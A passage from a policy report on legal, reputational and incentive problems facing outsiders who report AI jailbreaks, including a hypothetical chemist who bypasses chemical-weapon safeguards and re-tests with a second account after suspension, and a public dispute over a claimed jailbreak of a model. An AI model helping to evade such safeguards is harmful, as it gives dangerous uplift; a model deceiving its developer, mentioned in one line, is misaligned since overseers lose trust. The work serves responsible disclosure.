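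This promise covers suspensions as well as lawsuits, and it gives evaluators the publication deadline that the biology bounties lack. But evaluators have to apply, and each developer assesses them against its own published criteria. The microbiologist never applied, so she can't rely on the promise. The code is also voluntary, although signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

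California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks, if their work is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. Many of their colleagues, and everyone outside the company, are not protected. Members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services through a separate channel. These incidents are mostly events that have already caused harm, or in which a model has dangerously deceived its developer. The microbiologist's transcript describes neither, and the law gives people who use the channel no immunity for how they tested the model.

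New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The act provides no defence for an outsider who broke a developer's terms to find a problem. Whether Illinois' SB 315 or another state's AI law covers an independent researcher depends first on how it defines the people it protects. If the definition is limited to employees or appointed auditors, the researcher is not covered.

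### One test under US and UK law

Suppose a doctoral student in chemistry tests a chatbot's safeguards against chemical weapons. She uses her own paid account and finds a prompt that gets past them. The developer suspends the account and emails her to stop testing. She opens a second account, repeats the request to confirm the result, saves the answer and sends it to a colleague abroad for an opinion. Then she reports the jailbreak to the developer, whose safe harbor covers only security flaws.

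If she lives in the United States, her first test broke the terms of service but probably no criminal law. She used a valid account, and the Copyright Office does not regard a jailbreak prompt as circumvention. The second test carries more legal risk. The developer's email had withdrawn her permission, so her later access was unauthorised under the Justice Department's policy, though using a new account doesn't break section 1201 as the Copyright Office reads it. Prosecutors should still decline the case if they accept that she was doing security research. Whatever prosecutors decide, the developer could sue her under the CFAA if it can show enough loss. Keeping the answer is unlikely to be a crime if she has no violent purpose, but sending it abroad may have required an export licence.

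If she lives in the United Kingdom, the first test is again mainly a contract problem, with some uncertainty about the Computer Misuse Act. After the developer's email, she would find it hard to claim she thought she had permission, and the Act as passed gives her no research defence. Possessing the saved answer could be an offence under the Terrorism Act, a risk she would not face in the United States. She would rely on the exception for academic research, and a supervisor's approval and dated notes would help her prove it. Sending the file abroad raises export questions in the UK too. American law could also apply if the developer's computers are in the United States.

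In both countries, she took her greatest risks after she had enough to report. If she had stopped when the email arrived, the developer's staff could have run the second test and found a chemist to judge the answer.

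## Reputation, access and the incentives on each side

A developer can hurt a researcher without going to court. It can close her account, reject her application to its next bounty program, fix the flaw without crediting her, or tell the press that she found nothing. Developers also have reasons not to want reports in the first place.

### Losing the account

The microbiologist uses her chatbot for ordinary work, so a suspension would take away much more than the chance to test it. She could lose her saved conversations, prepaid credit and any tools she had built on the model. A researcher with a grant to study one company's models might be unable to finish the project.

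In their 2024 safe harbor paper, Longpre and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing public interest research. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers. Midjourney suspended researchers most often. An artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard for him to open new accounts. Only three of the seven developers compared in the paper appeared to have an appeals process.

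The same paper describes how the threat of suspension changed people's research. Many waited to see what happened to the first person who tried something. Some chose harmless subjects over dangerous ones, or showed their results only to close contacts, so the people who most needed a warning might not get one. Much of the testing used Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could run it on their own machines without risking an account. The paper bases this account on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. These conversations illustrate how suspensions discourage research, but they leave out anyone the risk had already deterred and can't be used to estimate how much research suspensions have prevented.

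Reports of more recent cases come mostly from the people affected. *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, is by a doctoral student in model security who lost an account over alleged "Cyber Abuse". The student says that a staff member reviewed the research and withdrew the warning, but that the account stayed locked, along with two years of conversations. A support worker then promised to investigate. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026), a development team says that OpenAI closed its account on 21 June while the team was testing its own app, and rejected its appeal. OpenAI's side of both cases is missing, but both complaints are plausible because an automated filter can mistake security testing for attack preparation.

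Anthropic publishes totals for its bans and appeals. The table combines figures from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Anthropic doesn't say how many of these people were researchers. Many were probably spammers or users in countries it doesn't serve, so the low success rate is weak evidence of a researcher's chances. The number of appeals is still a problem for her, because hers would have been one of about 280 a day in the second half of the year. Unless the staff who read her appeal can see that she has also filed a safety report, they may treat her like any other banned user.

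Social media platforms have also become less welcoming to jailbreakers. Reddit closed a jailbreak forum with more than 229,000 members in December 2025, while X was changing its rules to punish jailbreaking, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). These moves may slow the spread of dangerous techniques, but they also make it harder for unaffiliated testers to learn from one another and become known for their work.

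### Credit and future work

A software researcher can show an employer a public advisory with her name on it, but a participant in one of the biology bounties may have only a payment and a confidentiality agreement, even after the company has fixed the problem. A developer might also reject a report as minor and later retrain a filter that happens to block the same technique. The researcher could not show that her report led to the change.

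Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass it. For example, a researcher whose free model credits are up for renewal next month has a reason to soften a report of a serious finding. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programs, while applicants without contacts might hear nothing. This impression of favouritism can affect what people publish, even though it isn't proof of retaliation.

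### Pliny the Liberator and Fable 5

Less than two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an anonymous tester known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny posted several screenshots and what they said were the model's hidden instructions.

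An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company said Pliny had overcome only the model's reluctance to answer, not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. It concluded that some of Pliny's examples did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

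Outsiders can't tell from the screenshots whether Fable 5 gave dangerous answers. Pliny could have mistaken Claude Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic's logs might show which model wrote each answer, but the public can't see them. A specialist would need to read the full answers to judge whether they were dangerous. Anthropic could publish them to prove they were harmless, but if Pliny was right, that would spread dangerous information.

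The two sides also use the word "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic says a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Many testers would count any prompt that gets an answer the model was trained to refuse. Pliny and Anthropic could therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was a jailbreak. The hidden instructions add little to Pliny's case, since Anthropic publishes them.

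Anthropic's statement of 12 June, about the government's order to restrict the model, doesn't resolve the dispute either. It doesn't name Pliny, and it describes the potential jailbreaks disclosed to the company as harmless responses or minor findings that provided "no Mythos-specific uplift". That is a narrower claim than saying they gave no help, because an answer could be useful to an attacker even if a weaker model would also give it.

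Before the end of June, the security writer Schneier (2026) stated flatly in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks. Amazon's finding was also public by then, and a casual reader could easily have taken one claim as confirmation of the other.

Pliny already had a large following and could probably withstand a public denial, but the microbiologist could not. If a well-known company told reporters that her finding was trivial, her colleagues might believe it, and she could defend herself only by showing them the transcript she was trying to keep private.

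### The rewards for raising an alarm

Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), citing TIME, says that Pliny began publishing techniques after several companies ignored private warnings. Pliny now runs an online community of more than 20,000 people, has received money from the investor Marc Andreessen, and has worked with OpenAI on its safeguards. Pliny's case shows that a tester can gain followers, money and work from public jailbreaks, while private reports may bring only an automated reply. These rewards do not make Pliny's claims false.

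People who benefit from attention have a reason to announce a finding on the day a model launches, before checking whether a search engine gives the same answer. They can also exaggerate without meaning to. Suppose 200 people each try a model ten times, and it gives a dangerous-looking answer once in every 500 attempts. The public might see four alarming screenshots and none of the 1,996 failures. Testers without the relevant training may also overstate the danger because they don't notice that the model's instructions wouldn't work.

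Companies can also raise exaggerated alarms. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon showed officials how it had reached parts of the model that posed a national security threat. Anthropic's later tests on weaker models suggested that this was exaggerated. Axios asked why Amazon would damage a company in which it was a major investor. That investment gave Amazon a reason to keep quiet, while Anthropic needed to get its model back on sale, so an outsider can't judge how dangerous the finding was from either company's motives.

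A researcher who publishes a working technique also risks blame for what others do with it. If an attack follows, she may be unable to show that the attacker found the method elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's recent public release of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning of what can happen when a vendor makes legal threats or breaks its promises. Microsoft's customers bore the risk of that release, even if the company treated the researcher badly.

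The microbiologist can protect her reputation by claiming only what she knows. She could write that the model corrected a step, that she couldn't find the correction in the literature and hasn't tested it, and that she can't judge how much it would help someone without her training. If the developer later shows that the correction appears in an obscure textbook, her report will still be honest.

### What the developer stands to lose

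An accepted report can contradict what the developer has told customers or regulators. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but that someone probably would eventually. That prediction would make a later failure less embarrassing to admit. A company that has called its model impossible to jailbreak has more reason to dispute a report, especially if it grades the report itself.

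A developer can further damage its reputation by disputing or ignoring a report. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a claim by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that Anthropic had refused to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak before the government imposed export controls. Whether or not he was right, Anthropic had to defend its response to the report as well as the model.

#### Does a report increase the developer's liability?

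Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may lead developers to ignore reports. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a risk "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Negligence generally means failing to take reasonable care against a harm one could have foreseen. A detailed report makes the harm easier to foresee, and an injured person's lawyers may be able to obtain the report.

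OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, has been cited as evidence that developers worry about liability. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI later retreated from its support after a public backlash. The testimony shows that liability matters to OpenAI, but not that any company has left a jailbreak report unread because of it, since understaffing would also leave reports unanswered.

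Refusing to read reports also gives a company little protection. Courts can consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew, and a judge may look unfavorably on one that published an address for reports and then ignored the messages. The researcher also has a copy of the report and can discuss it publicly, as Barton-Cooper did after SpaceXAI did not respond to his.

Suppose a developer receives a report in March and someone uses the same technique in an attack in June. The developer's legal position would depend largely on what it did in between:

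| What the developer did | What the victim's lawyer might argue | What the developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offered no reporting channel | It should have known, and avoided finding out | Nobody gave it a specific warning |
| Received the report and did nothing | It knew of the danger and ignored it | Very little |
| Rated the finding minor and recorded why | It misjudged the danger | A specialist checked the finding against a reasonable baseline |
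| Repaired the flaw within a week | The repair was incomplete | It acted promptly and tested the result |

A record of a report therefore hurts the developer most when it did nothing, and a documented response should usually help. Fixing the problem also carries less legal risk than a developer might expect. In US federal courts, a victim generally can't use a repair made after the injury to prove negligence. That rule doesn't cover repairs made before the injury, but those are evidence that the developer took care.

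The liability argument is stronger when the developer can't repair the problem. If it has released the model's weights, a report may leave it knowing about a danger it has no good way to remove. A cautious lawyer might then prefer that nobody had looked for the danger. It is also uncertain how courts will apply negligence law to AI misuse, because a developer can argue that the attacker caused the harm. This uncertainty may discourage a developer from keeping records, even if they would eventually help it.

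Legislators could keep some reports out of court. A 2005 US law does this for information about medical errors that hospitals share with patient safety organisations. But a similar rule for AI could deprive victims of their best evidence that a developer knew of a danger. A narrower version would protect internal analysis only if the developer had answered the report and acted by a deadline.

### Remedies and their limits

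A developer can settle most questions of credit when the report arrives. It can give the researcher a dated receipt, tell her if someone else reported the problem first, and ask whether she wants to be named. After fixing the problem, it can publish a notice that credits her without revealing anything dangerous. If several people found the technique independently, it can name them all. Public credit is risky in weapons cases because people with bad intentions can learn who knows the technique. The developer could instead give her a private letter confirming that her report was serious and useful, which she could show to an employer or funder.

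During an appeal, the developer can block the dangerous subject and leave the rest of the account open. The microbiologist could then read her old conversations and use the model for other work while a person reviewed her case. Her report's tracking number should appear in the appeal file so the reviewer can see why she asked the question. If the developer suspects someone is building a weapon, it may need to suspend the whole account at once, but it could still let an honest user recover her harmless files.

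Published statistics would let outsiders see how a developer treats the reports it receives. The following notice is an illustration with invented figures:

> From January to June we received 120 reports of dangerous capabilities and safeguard bypasses. We confirmed 18 and rated 5 of them high or critical. We fixed 11, half of them within 9 days, and accepted the risk in 2 cases. The remaining 5 are still open, and the oldest has been open for 143 days. We suspended the accounts of 4 people who had sent reports, and restored 3 of them.

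If a company published only the average time for completed repairs, it could look fast while its hardest cases stayed open for years. A low number of reports may mean that the safeguards are strong or that people have stopped reporting problems. Companies could also count differently, for example by treating ten variations on one technique as a single report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearinghouse to publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the repair time for each model, which would make the figures easier to compare.

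An independent grader could have resolved much of the Pliny dispute. Pliny would have supplied the conversation identifiers, Anthropic would have opened the matching logs, and specialists would have read the answers in private. The grader could then have announced which model produced the answers and whether they gave meaningful help, without publishing them. But this works only if both sides cooperate, and an anonymous tester may not want to hand over identifiers that lead to an account. The grader also needs funding from someone other than the developer it is judging, or at least from several competing developers.

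Researchers without an employer in the field could ask a university or non-profit to vouch for them. The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media research by acting as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, could help choose these organisations. They warn that the arrangement would fail if developers accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics.

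A university that is held responsible for misuse may also turn away anyone unusual. It would probably accept the microbiologist, who has a profession and a plausible reason for her question, but it might refuse a talented hobbyist or someone who insists on anonymity. Those people still need a way to report without a sponsor.
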